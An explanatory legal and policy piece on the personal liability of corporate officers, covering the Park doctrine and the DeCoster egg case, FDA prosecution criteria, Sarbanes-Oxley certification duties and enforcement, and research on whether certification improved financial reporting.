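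The department may exclude the managers of a convicted company even if they have not been convicted themselves. It excluded Hermelin in 2010 after Ethex pleaded guilty, some months before he did. For an officer at a drug company, exclusion can easily be worse than the sentence. Officers also have a reason to be careful about coming forward, because their company's guilty plea can lead to a long ban for them whatever they personally did.

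### *DeCoster* and prison for failing to prevent a violation

Quality Egg kept five million hens in 73 barns in Iowa. Jack DeCoster owned the company and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Some of the company's tests of hens and barns came back positive for salmonella in 2006, and positive results grew more frequent up to the autumn of 2010. No federal rule required egg tests until July 2010. From 2006 until then, the company tested its eggs once, and the results were negative. It ran that test in April 2009, after an outbreak at a Minnesota restaurant that bought from it.

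The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention linked 1,939 reported cases across the country to that summer's outbreak and estimated that about 56,000 people had fallen ill. FDA inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. The company's eggs tested positive at about 39 times the national rate.

Investigators also found that employees had falsified food safety records, bribed a Department of Agriculture inspector to release substandard eggs, and changed packing dates in a way that misled state regulators. The company's safety plan described flock testing that the company had never done. Some of the evidence concerned the DeCosters personally. Peter had given Walmart inaccurate information about sanitation, and one employee was ready to testify that Jack had scolded him for not moving a pallet of eggs in time to avoid an inspection.

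Each of the DeCosters pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor. The government agreed that its investigation had found nobody at Quality Egg who knew, before the FDA investigated, that the eggs were contaminated. This was partly because the company had hardly tested any eggs. The district judge called the company's sanitation egregious and sentenced each man to three months, but told them he would appeal if he were in their position.

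The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the Midwest, upheld the sentences in 2016. The three judges on the panel each wrote an opinion, and Keisler and colleagues reprint all three.

Judge Diana Murphy wrote the lead opinion. The DeCosters had relied on cases in which courts refused to allow imprisonment for another person's act. Murphy replied that under *Park* an officer is liable for his own failure to prevent the violation. Jack had decided which barns to test and Peter had run much of the salmonella and rodent control. She agreed with the district judge that both knew or should have known that the eggs needed testing, so in her view they were imprisoned for their own negligence. She also held that the sentences would be constitutional even though the offence requires no guilty mind, because three months was a relatively small penalty and a misdemeanor did not gravely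 damage a person's reputation.

Judge Raymond Gruender voted with Murphy on narrower grounds. He agreed that imprisonment for someone else's act would raise serious constitutional concerns. To avoid them, he read *Park* as requiring negligence for any conviction of this kind. He pointed out that Justice Stewart had read it the same way in 1975 and that the majority had not contradicted him. He joined Murphy's reasoning on imprisonment only so far as it rested on the DeCosters' negligence.

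Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He thought the Constitution required some measure of a guilty mind before a court could send anyone to prison. He saw none in these men, who had not known their eggs were contaminated and had recalled hundreds of millions of them when the FDA warned of the contamination. He doubted that the government had shown even negligence.

Two of the three judges held that a court may imprison a negligent officer. A different majority, Gruender and Beam, thought that imprisonment based on position alone would be constitutionally doubtful. A chief executive whose subordinates hid a problem despite a sound inspection system could still make that argument. Murphy's point about reputation may be weaker for drug and device executives. She noted that the record showed no civil penalties for the DeCosters beyond their sentences. The Purdue executives, however, faced 12 years of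 exclusion.

The DeCosters then asked the Supreme Court to overrule both *Dotterweich* and *Park*. The Court declined to hear the case in May 2017, according to Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*, and the Eighth Circuit's ruling still stands.

### How the FDA chooses its cases

The offence is broad but prosecutions are few, so the choice of defendant matters a great deal. The FDA recommends cases and the Justice Department decides whether to bring them. A year after *Park*, the FDA's compliance chief, Sam Fine, said the agency as a rule did not recommend charging a company without also charging the individuals responsible, according to FDLI's *7th Annual Eric M. Blumberg Memorial Lecture*. He said its lawyers also considered how likely a case was to succeed.

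For many years the FDA also said it would ordinarily seek criminal penalties only against people who had received a prior warning or other notice. Its 2007 manual still included this assurance. In March 2010 the FDA's commissioner told a senator that the agency would make more use of misdemeanor cases to hold officers accountable. Keisler and colleagues point out that the assurance was gone by the manual's 2015 edition.

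The FDA published its criteria in early 2011, after the law firm Ropes & Gray had pressed for them with a freedom of information request. They now appear in section 6-5-3 of the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*. Staff are to consider the officer's position and authority over the violation, and then

- whether the violation harmed the public or could have done so,
- whether it was obvious,
- whether it was part of a pattern, or followed warnings that the company ignored,
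- whether it was widespread,
- whether it was serious,
- how strong the legal and factual case is, and
- whether a prosecution would be a sensible use of the agency's resources.

Under the manual, an officer's knowledge or participation may be relevant but is not necessary. The manual describes officers as liable without proof of "intent or even negligence", in a passage quoted by the law firm Emord & Associates. That description is hard to reconcile with Gruender's reading of *Park*.

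The criteria do not include honesty with the agency. An officer who ignored a warning letter does badly under them, and in practice so does an officer who lied, because lies tend to come with obvious and repeated violations. But an officer who promptly reported a serious problem gets no explicit credit. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) stresses that federal prosecutors can bring a case whether or not it meets the criteria.

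### The fairness objection

Defence lawyers object most to prison. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which joined others in filing a brief in support of the DeCosters, argues on its page *DeCoster v. United States* that officers can hardly ever defend themselves against these charges and that a conviction carries serious consequences beyond the sentence. Keisler and colleagues add that older courts tolerated this kind of liability because the penalty was a small fine, and that several state supreme courts struck down jail terms for it. The government itself told the justices in *Park* that a case involving prison would raise more serious constitutional problems.

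The petition's strongest complaint is about procedure. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to an offence that does not mention negligence, and the judge then found at sentencing that they had been negligent. He only had to find this more likely than not, and he did so without resolving a dispute between the two sides' experts about what had caused the outbreak and how well the company's precautions should have worked. He also did not compare the DeCosters' conduct with industry practice. Gruender correctly answered that they had agreed in their pleas to let the judge find the facts, but that will do little to reassure an officer deciding whether to plead.

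In the Quality Egg case, the government replied that the DeCosters knew how insanitary their barns were and therefore knew that their eggs carried an increased risk. It also argued that a prison term would be lawful without proof of a guilty mind. Murphy supported this second argument with *United States v. Greenbaum* (1943), in which another appeals court upheld a three-month prison sentence for a company president who had shipped bad eggs. That court reasoned that these offences can injure many people, and that enforcement would be difficult or even impossible if the government had to prove guilty knowledge. *Greenbaum* also weakens the petition's claim that nobody went to prison for a Park offence before 2011, though the case slightly predates *Dotterweich*.

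Supporters of the doctrine can also point out that the government uses it sparingly. Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017), written for the law firm's clients, says that the Justice Department rarely uses it to seek prison time. The cases in the table mostly support this, since the longest terms went to the Synthes executives, and there was evidence of knowing misconduct by them. But this restraint is a matter of policy, and Bentivoglio and colleagues argue that officers need legal protection too.

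Keisler and colleagues propose that when the government thinks an officer deserves prison, it should charge the felony and prove intent to defraud or mislead. That would have been fairer to the Synthes executives, whom prosecutors accused of acting knowingly. It would also have kept the DeCosters out of prison, because they did not know their eggs were contaminated. One reason they did not know was that they had not tested the eggs.

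## What do chief executives sign under Sarbanes-Oxley, and what follows if it is false?

Executives also pleaded ignorance in the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The Congressional Research Service (2006) lists the scandals' recurring elements as fraudulent accounting, self-enrichment by officers, insider trading and the destruction or falsification of records. Two days after WorldCom's announcement, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies, each with revenue above $1.2 billion, to swear that to their knowledge their companies' recent reports were materially accurate and complete. Congress made certification a permanent requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became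 law on July 30. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels (2002) told its clients that section 906 took effect at once, while section 302 had to wait for SEC rules due at the end of August.

Three sections of the Act put the two officers personally at risk.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 | Section 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer must do | Sign a statement about the report, the company's controls and what the auditors have heard | Sign a shorter statement about the report alone | Repay a year's bonuses and share profits if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts |
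| Officer's mental state | Varies by clause | Knowledge | None |
| Who enforces it | SEC | Justice Department | SEC |
| Consequences | Civil penalties and bans from office | Up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine | Loss of the money |

### The section 302 certification, clause by clause

The SEC prescribes the wording, which has five numbered paragraphs. In shortened form, the officer certifies that

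1. the officer has reviewed the report;
2. based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing material that would make its statements misleading;
3. based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition, results and cash flows in all material respects;
4. the signing officers are responsible for the company's disclosure controls and its internal control over financial reporting, have designed them or supervised their design, and have evaluated the disclosure controls and published their conclusions in the report; and
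5. the signing officers have told the outside auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant weaknesses in internal control, and about any fraud, large or small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. In paragraph 3, the chief executive certifies slightly more than compliance with accounting rules, because a company can follow every rule and still give a misleading impression of its finances.

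The phrase "based on my knowledge" appears only in paragraphs 2 and 3. A chief executive who sincerely believes a set of wrong figures therefore has not made a false statement under either paragraph, however careless the belief. But one who signs without reading the report has made a false statement under paragraph 1, and one who never evaluated the controls has made a false statement under paragraph 4. Both statements are false even if every figure in the report is right, and it is hard for officers to plead ignorance of what they personally did.

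Lawyers disagree about how much fault the SEC must prove. In *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), law professor Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg argue that the certification rule covers negligent as well as intentional conduct. That reading fits the paragraphs about reviewing and evaluating well, but it is less suited to the two paragraphs that concern only what the officer knows.

Paragraph 4 deals with two sets of controls. Internal control over financial reporting is narrower and covers the accounts, such as who may approve a payment or how often somebody counts the stock. Disclosure controls cover everything the report must include, whether numerical or not. If a laboratory finds a defect in a company's best-selling product, these controls should get the result to whoever decides whether investors must hear about it, in time for the next report. Before 2002 a chief executive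 could treat the design of such a system as somebody else's job. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's law firm note *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) describes the change as a specific requirement that the two officers become personally involved in how the company captures material information.

Paragraph 5 comes closest to a duty of candor, but the officers owe it to the auditors and the audit committee, not to the SEC. Congress was relying on private gatekeepers. Auditors who hear that a warehouse's records are unreliable will test them more thoroughly, and an audit committee that hears of a fraud can dismiss the people behind it. The most serious control problems, called material weaknesses, should also become public, because section 404 of the Act requires management to report each year on whether internal control is effective.

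### Section 906 and its two tiers

*Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (U.S. Code, 2015) requires the two officers to provide a section 906 certification with each periodic report that contains financial statements. They certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the Securities Exchange Act and that its information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects. The certification does not cover controls, auditors or weaknesses. A chief executive who lies only about having evaluated the controls may therefore violate section 302 without clearly committing the crime in section 906.

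The crime has two tiers (Business Crimes Bulletin, 2002). An officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. An officer who knows this and "willfully" certifies the report faces up to 20 years, a fine of up to $5 million, or both. If willfulness has its usual meaning, the upper tier adds very little for the prosecution to prove, because few chief executives of public companies could know that a report was false without also knowing that it was illegal to certify it.

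An officer might also refuse to sign. The Bulletin observed that section 906, despite its title, did not appear to punish this. Joseph Biden, then a senator and the section's primary author, asked the Justice Department about the gap. The department replied, in a letter printed in the Congressional Record's *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763* (2003), that it could prosecute a willful failure to file under the general criminal provision of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers willful violations of the statute and of the SEC's rules. The letter gave the maximum term as 10 years, although Sarbanes-Oxley had just raised it to 20. The same provision would also let prosecutors charge an officer who willfully signed a false Section 302 certification, so the civil and criminal certifications are less separate than they first appear.

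An officer who doubts a report must therefore get it corrected, certify it falsely or break the law by not signing. Both certifications are required only at companies that file reports with the SEC, so whether the head of an AI company signs them depends on how the company has raised money.

### Section 304 and *SEC v. Jensen*

Section 304 applies when misconduct leads a company to break financial reporting rules and the company therefore has to issue a restatement, a corrected version of accounts it has already published. The chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out, along with any profit from selling the company's shares in that period.

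Section 304 mentions "misconduct" but does not specify whose. The question reached the Ninth Circuit in a case about Basin Water, a water treatment company. The SEC alleged that the company's chief executive, Peter Jensen, and finance chief, Thomas Tekulve, had overstated its results. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, had ruled for both men. He held that section 304 applied only if the officers were themselves involved in the misconduct. He also held that the SEC's certification rule required officers to file a certification but did not let the agency sue them if what they certified was false.

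In *U.S. SEC v. Jensen*, decided in 2016, the appeals court reversed both rulings. It held that the SEC can sue officers who certify false or misleading statements as well as those who fail to certify, and that officers must repay the money even if the misconduct was someone else's at the company. The first holding kept the certification from becoming an empty formality, at least in the western states. The second makes section 304 the part of Sarbanes-Oxley that most resembles the Park doctrine, since an innocent officer can owe money solely because of the position. However, the officer loses only money earned while the accounts were wrong, and does not go to prison or get a criminal record.

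The judges also ordered a new trial because the SEC had been entitled to a jury, but the parties settled before it took place. Under the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Peter L. Jensen* (2017), Jensen repaid $1,551,077 under section 304, paid a $130,000 penalty and accepted a three-year ban from serving as an officer or director of a public company. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Tekulve paid the same penalty, according to an SEC order, and accepted a one-year ban, but he owed only $1,200 under section 304. The repayment depends on what the officer received during the year, so the size of the sanction can vary greatly between signers.

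Section 304 can discourage candor. Because a restatement triggers the repayment, an officer who finds an old error and insists on correcting it may lose last year's bonus. The other two sections encourage correction, because an officer who leaves a known error in place will have to sign new certifications despite it, and each of those can be a crime. Since 2023, stock exchange rules have also required listed companies to recover excess incentive pay after a restatement even if there was no misconduct, which increases what officers can lose by admitting an error.

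### One piece of bad news and four managers

A chief executive cannot check the stock in every warehouse, so most large companies use sub-certification, in which lower-level managers sign their own assurances each quarter and send them up the chain. No statute prescribes the wording, so companies write their own. A typical letter asks managers to confirm that they know of no significant errors in their unit's records, or to list any exceptions.

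Suppose a clerk at one depot of a company that sells industrial pumps finds that $3 million worth of pumps recorded in the books are not on the shelves.

The clerk tells the **warehouse supervisor**, who does not sign a sub-certification because the company only asks for them from site managers and above. The supervisor thinks somebody has miscounted and does not see this as a matter for investors. If the supervisor simply orders a recount, nobody more senior hears about it, and nobody has signed anything false.

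Suppose the supervisor does mention it to the depot manager. The quarterly letter is due on Friday, but the recount will take two weeks. The manager expects the pumps to turn up, doesn't want to alarm the division over a counting error, and signs with no exceptions listed. This is probably the most common kind of failure. The letter is misleading, but the manager could defend it fairly sincerely.

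A more careful depot manager lists the $3 million shortage in the letter to the **division controller**, the head of accounting for that part of the business. The company tells controllers to report only errors above $5 million, so the controller leaves the shortage out of the division's letter, as instructed.

A controller who reports the shortage anyway passes it to the corporate controller, who is reading letters from 12 divisions the day before the report is due. Three other divisions have similar shortages, and the four total $14 million, which would matter to investors. But each one looks small, and the corporate controller's summary for the finance chief describes them as minor inventory differences under review.

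The chief executive and finance chief then sign. Because they do not know about the missing pumps, their statements under paragraphs 2 and 3 are true, and they have not committed the crime in section 906. The SEC could still ask whether they had really designed and evaluated a system that let $14 million go unreported through four managers. Neither certification law applies to those managers, since Congress required signatures only from the two top officers. A manager who falsified the inventory records would break a separate SEC rule that applies to anyone, but one who only wrote a vague letter would mostly risk being fired.

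A company can fix these failures by letting supervisors report directly, asking managers what worries them as well as what they know, setting low thresholds and having somebody add up the small items. In 2002 the SEC recommended that companies form a disclosure committee to consider what is material, which would help with the last of these. But a company that cares mainly about protecting its signers will want sub-certification letters that report no exceptions, because a clean set is good evidence that the chief executive signed in good faith, while a written exception is evidence that the chief executive knew of a problem.

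### HealthSouth and the difficulty of proving knowledge

Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive of the Alabama hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy was behind the fraud. His lawyers argued that the witnesses had hidden it from him and were lying to shorten their sentences.

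In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reported that many legal observers had thought the case ideal for prosecutors. Nobody doubted that HealthSouth's reports were false or that Scrushy had certified them, but his signatures did little to help prosecutors because section 906 also required proof that he knew the reports were false. The main witnesses on that point had confessed to fraud and hoped for leniency.

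In 2007 he settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million and accepted a permanent ban from running a public company. In 2009 an Alabama judge, deciding a shareholder lawsuit without a jury, found under the lower civil standard of proof that he had known of the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The burden of proof and the choice of witnesses therefore seem to explain the outcome of the criminal case better than any weakness in the wording he signed. Two of the finance chiefs who worked for him, Weston Smith and William Owens, pleaded guilty to charges that included violations of Sarbanes-Oxley.

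### QSGI and false statements about controls

Top executives at QSGI, a Florida company that resold used computer equipment, knew about its accounting problems. Staff at its Minnesota site removed parts from machines to sell or use in repairs, while the books still recorded the machines as intact. The site's accounting staff left in late 2007, and their replacements had no accounting background. The company introduced new controls in February 2008, but employees widely ignored them for the rest of the year.

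According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Marc Sherman* (2015), senior managers, including chief executive Marc Sherman, discussed all this openly among themselves in the last days of 2008 and agreed to deal with it in 2009. Sherman then certified that he and the finance chief had told the auditors about every significant deficiency in the company's controls, although they had not. The annual report also stated that he had taken part in evaluating those controls against a standard published framework, but he had not taken part and was unfamiliar with the framework.

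When QSGI was about to exceed its borrowing limit, its finance chief, Edward Cummings, and others recorded inventory and customer debts up to a week early so that the company could borrow more from its main creditor. But the SEC's *In the Matter of Edward L. Cummings, CPA* (2014) also found that he was not aware of any entries being shifted between public reporting periods in a way that would have materially affected the accuracy of the financial statements.

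In its QSGI order against Sherman, the SEC found that he had lied about what he had done and what he had told the auditors, and it treated those lies as securities fraud. It did not find that the published accounts were materially wrong. The SEC reasoned that information that calls management's integrity into question is itself material to shareholders, and that the auditors would have changed their procedures had they known. A signer can therefore be liable for a false account of a process even if nobody shows that the process led to a bad result.

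Sherman paid $7,500 and accepted a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director. Cummings paid $23,000 and also accepted bans, the SEC announced when it brought the charges in July 2014. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. A $7,500 penalty is unlikely to worry the head of a large company, though the ban matters far more than the money to someone who runs public companies for a living.

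### Signatures in private lawsuits

When a company's share price collapses after an accounting problem, investors often sue the officers for fraud and cite the certifications the officers signed. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors must start the case with facts that create a strong inference that each defendant meant to deceive or was severely reckless. They must do this before they can obtain the company's internal documents, so a signed statement that turned out to be false looks like valuable evidence.

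Courts have generally refused to treat a false certification as sufficient evidence of fraudulent intent. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that doing so would let investors establish intent whenever a public company made an accounting mistake, which would make the pleading requirements of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 meaningless. It held that the signature supports an inference of fraud only if the officer was severely reckless in signing, for instance by ignoring glaring irregularities or other warning signs. The Fifth and Ninth Circuits have taken much the same view.

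This seems fair, since otherwise the pump company's officers would face a fraud trial over a depot they had never heard of. But it also limits the signature's effect. Even with it, investors will usually lose unless they can point to warning signs, and those signs already give them most of a fraud case.

### How often the government uses these powers

No agency appears to publish a running count of section 906 cases. The best figures come from July 2007, when the U.S. Department of Justice reviewed five years of work by its corporate fraud task force. It counted 1,236 convictions, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Only three of the former finance chiefs on its list, Smith and Owens of HealthSouth and Steven Garfinkel of the medical finance company DVI, were convicted of directly violating Sarbanes-Oxley. That count covers only finance chiefs in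 the early years, but it leaves little doubt that prosecutors convicted most of these executives of other offenses.

In July 2012, *The Wall Street Journal* published a report headlined "Law's Big Weapon Sits Idle". *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used* (2012), a law firm's post that draws on the report, links the shortage of cases to the government's doubts about whether it could persuade jurors that a crime had occurred in complex financial matters. It also argues that leaving the threat unused encourages executives to ignore the rest of the Act. Francine McKenna, writing in *Boston Review*, cited the history of the certification provisions as a reason to doubt that the government would enforce later financial reforms either.

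The SEC's record is only slightly better. It brought fewer than two dozen actions against chief executives and finance chiefs under its certification rule from 2020 to 2024, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog summary. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone, it filed 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) identifies only one case in more than 20 years in which the SEC's sole charge against an officer was knowingly signing a false certification, and none that rested solely on an officer's negligence in certifying. Most defendants ran very small companies. The paper describes enforcement against officers of S&P 500 companies as "nearly nonexistent".

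They regard this as a deliberate choice by the agency and a failure to carry out what Congress intended. Carter Ledyard & Milburn, describing the same pattern more neutrally, says the SEC usually adds false certification to a case that already involves fraud or significant accounting irregularities, and seems to have no interest in certifications that are only technically inaccurate. That restraint makes some sense, because an officer who expected a lawsuit over every small mistake would be tempted to qualify everything. The near absence of large companies from these cases is harder to defend. Their officers may sign more carefully and have better lawyers and controls, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

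### What the signature adds to fraud law

Lying in a company report was illegal long before 2002. The Business Crimes Bulletin pointed out that federal law and SEC regulations already required public companies to disclose material information and present their results fairly and accurately. An officer who knowingly took part in a false report could face charges of securities fraud, wire fraud or making false statements to the government. A criminal charge under section 906 likewise requires proof of what the officer knew. Prosecutors who have that proof can choose among several offences, but the signature is little help without it, as the Scrushy trial showed.

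The signature adds more in civil cases, because it settles who made the statement, which can otherwise be difficult. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that under the main anti-fraud rule the maker of a statement is the person or entity with ultimate authority over it. Lawyers, accountants and other staff may draft an annual report, but the chief executive's certification is written in the first person and signed by the chief executive, so only the chief executive can be its maker. The SEC cited *Janus* in both QSGI orders.

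Section 302 also produces statements that executives would not otherwise make. Without it, Sherman could have left his company's controls unevaluated and said nothing publicly about his part in them. Because he had to certify that he had evaluated them, his failure to do so made the certification false. The certification simplified the SEC's case but was not indispensable, since the SEC had other grounds, including a rule that forbids officers to mislead auditors and another against falsifying company records.

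An executive who has to sign a five-paragraph certification every quarter has a reason to ask questions before signing, and subordinates who know this have a reason to prepare answers. This benefit is the hardest to measure. Court records cannot show how often it occurs, because a problem corrected before the report is filed does not lead to a case.

### The proposal to sign twice a year

The SEC may soon reduce how often officers sign. In May 2026 it proposed letting public companies replace their quarterly reports with a single half-year report on a new Form 10-S, and it took comments until July 6 (SEC, 2026). White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers* explains that the certification requirements in sections 302 and 906 would apply to the new form as they do to quarterly reports. An officer whose company chose the new form would sign two periodic reports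 a year, one half-yearly and one annual, instead of the current four.

Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026) reported that three investor groups, the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute, warned that the change would widen gaps in information and raise costs for advisers and their clients. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the change's benefits and understated its harms. The change was still only a proposal on November 24.

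The QSGI case illustrates what might be lost under half-yearly reporting. Sherman signed one of his false certifications in May 2009, for the first-quarter report, and the company filed for bankruptcy on July 2. On a half-yearly schedule, he would not have had to sign anything between the annual report in March and the bankruptcy.

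## Did certification make company reports more truthful?

Court records include only the false certifications that someone caught, so researchers have used share prices, accounting data and experiments on honesty to study whether signing changed what companies reported. They have found some improvement after 2002 but cannot show that signing caused it. Companies that admitted problems early seem to have suffered for doing so.

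### How investors reacted to the sworn statements

In June 2002 the SEC ordered executives of large companies to swear that their companies' recent reports were accurate. The order created something close to an experiment, because it exempted smaller companies and the large ones complied on different days. If investors learned anything from a sworn statement, they should have bid up the company's shares when it arrived.

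Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied the 688 companies that had to submit sworn certifications by August 14. They found no significant change in share prices for companies that certified or for those that did not. More than 95% met the deadline, and the rest were already bankrupt or in well-publicized accounting trouble. Haslem explained in a 2007 Florida State University release that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

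Other researchers did find a reaction. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reported that certifying companies' shares rose more, on average, than general market movements would explain. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2005) provides the most detailed evidence of a gain, covering 40 parent companies of banks. Hirtle worked out how each bank's shares usually moved with an index of bank shares and treated any movement beyond that as an abnormal return. If a bank's shares usually rise 1% when the index rises 1%, but one day rise 1.8% with the same rise in the index, the abnormal return is 0.8%.

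The banks' shares gained an average of 0.2% to 0.3% on the days they certified, too little to rule out chance. But the first two banks to certify, on July 31, gained more than 2%, and the banks that had not yet certified gained between 0.45% and 0.75% that day. Hirtle attributes this to investors, who saw two banks certify early and concluded that the others would too. Adding the July 31 gain to the gain on the day each bank certified gives 0.85% to 1%.

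The choice of dates may therefore account for part of the disagreement. Measuring only at each company's own certification date misses what investors had worked out earlier, and Hirtle's banks showed no clear gain on that measure either. The other likely reason is that banks are hard to judge from outside. They lend to small firms that only they know well, and they can change their trading positions within days. The gains were larger at banks with more of this kind of business, and at banks whose credit ratings the rating agencies disagreed on. An effect confined to a few dozen opaque companies would be easy to miss in an average over 688 companies of every kind. However, Federal Reserve examiners already spot-checked the banks' figures, which should have left investors with less to worry about.

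Hirtle's result depends heavily on a single day in July, when unrelated news could have lifted bank shares. Hirtle tested for this with the next 25 largest bank holding companies, which the SEC's order did not cover, and found no abnormal gain. These companies were much smaller, with average assets of about $10 billion compared with $85 billion for those that had to certify. But the smaller banks in the certifying group also gained, so the effect was probably real, at least for banks.

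But the sworn statements largely concerned reports that companies had already filed, so a rise in share price shows that investors had feared something worse, not that executives had become more truthful.

Some companies voluntarily included a statement signed by their top officers before the law required one. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that these companies were less likely to inflate their income, and suggested that section 302 might make other companies more credible too. The finding is weak support for that suggestion, because companies with clean books had less to fear from signing and may have been the ones that volunteered. Once every company has to sign, investors can no longer use the signature to identify the careful ones, so the requirement helps only if it changes how less careful companies behave.

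### Fewer tricks in the accounts, and perhaps more in the business

Managers can make profits look better in two ways. One is accrual-based earnings management, which adjusts accruals, the part of profit that comes from estimates and timing rather than cash. Suppose a furniture company has led investors to expect a profit of $10 million but is heading for $9 million. The finance chief had assumed that customers would fail to pay $3 million of what they owe, and now lowers the estimate to $2 million. This raises profit by $1 million, although no money has changed hands.

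Alternatively, the chief executive can cancel $1 million of advertising, or offer steep discounts in December to customers who would otherwise have bought in January. This is called real earnings management. The company may be worse off next year, but its accounts accurately record that it spent less or sold more this year.

A chief executive takes a risk by certifying accounts that include an estimate of unpaid bills they don't believe, but can sign with a fairly clear conscience after cancelling the advertising, because the report is still true.

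Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, measured both kinds at 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. Their paper appeared in *The Accounting Review* the following year and became a standard reference. Companies do not label their manipulation, so the three economists estimated what normal accruals would be and treated the remainder as discretionary:

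DA = TA/A − [k₁(1/A) + k₂(ΔREV − ΔAR)/A + k₃(PPE/A)]

DA stands for discretionary accruals and TA for total accruals, which are profit minus the cash the business brought in. A is the company's total assets a year earlier, ΔREV is the change in its revenue, ΔAR is the change in what customers owe it, and PPE is its property, plant and equipment. The part in square brackets is the accruals expected of a company with that size, growth and equipment. The economists estimated the three coefficients separately for each industry and year. In most of their tests they used the size of DA and ignored its sign, because an entry that raises profit this year usually lowers it later.

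To detect real earnings management, the researchers looked for companies with unusually low cash flow for their sales, unusually high production or unusually low spending on things like research and advertising. High production is suspicious because making more units spreads a factory's fixed costs over all of them, which makes each sale look more profitable even if the extra units go unsold.

Accrual-based manipulation rose steadily from 1987, was especially high in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Most of the fall was in entries that increased profit, the kind Congress was worried about. Real manipulation instead declined before 2002 and rose afterwards. The same pattern held among companies that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts, which had the most obvious motive to manipulate earnings.

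Cohen and colleagues suspect that managers switched methods because auditors and regulators are less likely to question a business decision than an accounting entry. They cite a 2005 survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, in which 80% of participants said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

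The formula can easily misclassify ordinary events as manipulation. The economists examined the accounts of 12 companies with extreme scores and found that more than half had written down assets or paid for a restructuring. Write-downs, restructurings and advertising cuts are all common in a downturn like that of 2001. The economists controlled for economic growth when they analyzed what drove the trends, but that removes only part of the problem.

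A later paper, *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, found that both accrual-based manipulation (through accounting entries) and real manipulation fell soon after the new rules, which contradicts the idea that companies switched from one to the other. In the long run, real manipulation stayed lower, but accrual-based manipulation returned to its old level. The two papers agree that accrual-based manipulation fell at first. On this evidence, the improvement may well have been temporary, and it is unclear whether real manipulation rose.

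Nobody can say how much of the initial fall was due to certification. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the consulting work they could sell to companies they audited, strengthened audit committees, lengthened prison sentences and required audits of internal controls. Executives were also watching their peers go on trial. Cohen and colleagues say their analysis cannot separate the Act's effects from those of the bad publicity and the prosecutions, let alone isolate the effect of one section. A comparison group of companies without certification would have helped, but the SEC extended certification to all listed companies within weeks of the August deadline.

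Cunningham (2025), criticizing the Act as a whole in testimony to the House of Representatives, argued that restatements remain common and that the quality of reporting has not improved in proportion to the effort companies put into compliance. Cunningham also argued that companies now design their controls so that an auditor can check them, whether or not the controls work. The testimony is an argument rather than a study, but research on restatements supports some of it.

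### What happened to companies that admitted weaknesses

A better test of candor is whether companies admit problems they certainly have. The annual report that the chief executive and finance chief certify includes management's section 404 statement on whether the company's controls are effective. If a company later corrects its accounts and concedes that weak controls were to blame, researchers know the weakness existed at the time and can check whether the original report disclosed it.

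Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had control weaknesses and had published incorrect accounts. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness during the period when their accounts were wrong. The others had said that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The proportion that reported a weakness also fell over time. Better controls cannot explain the fall, since every company in the sample had a weakness.

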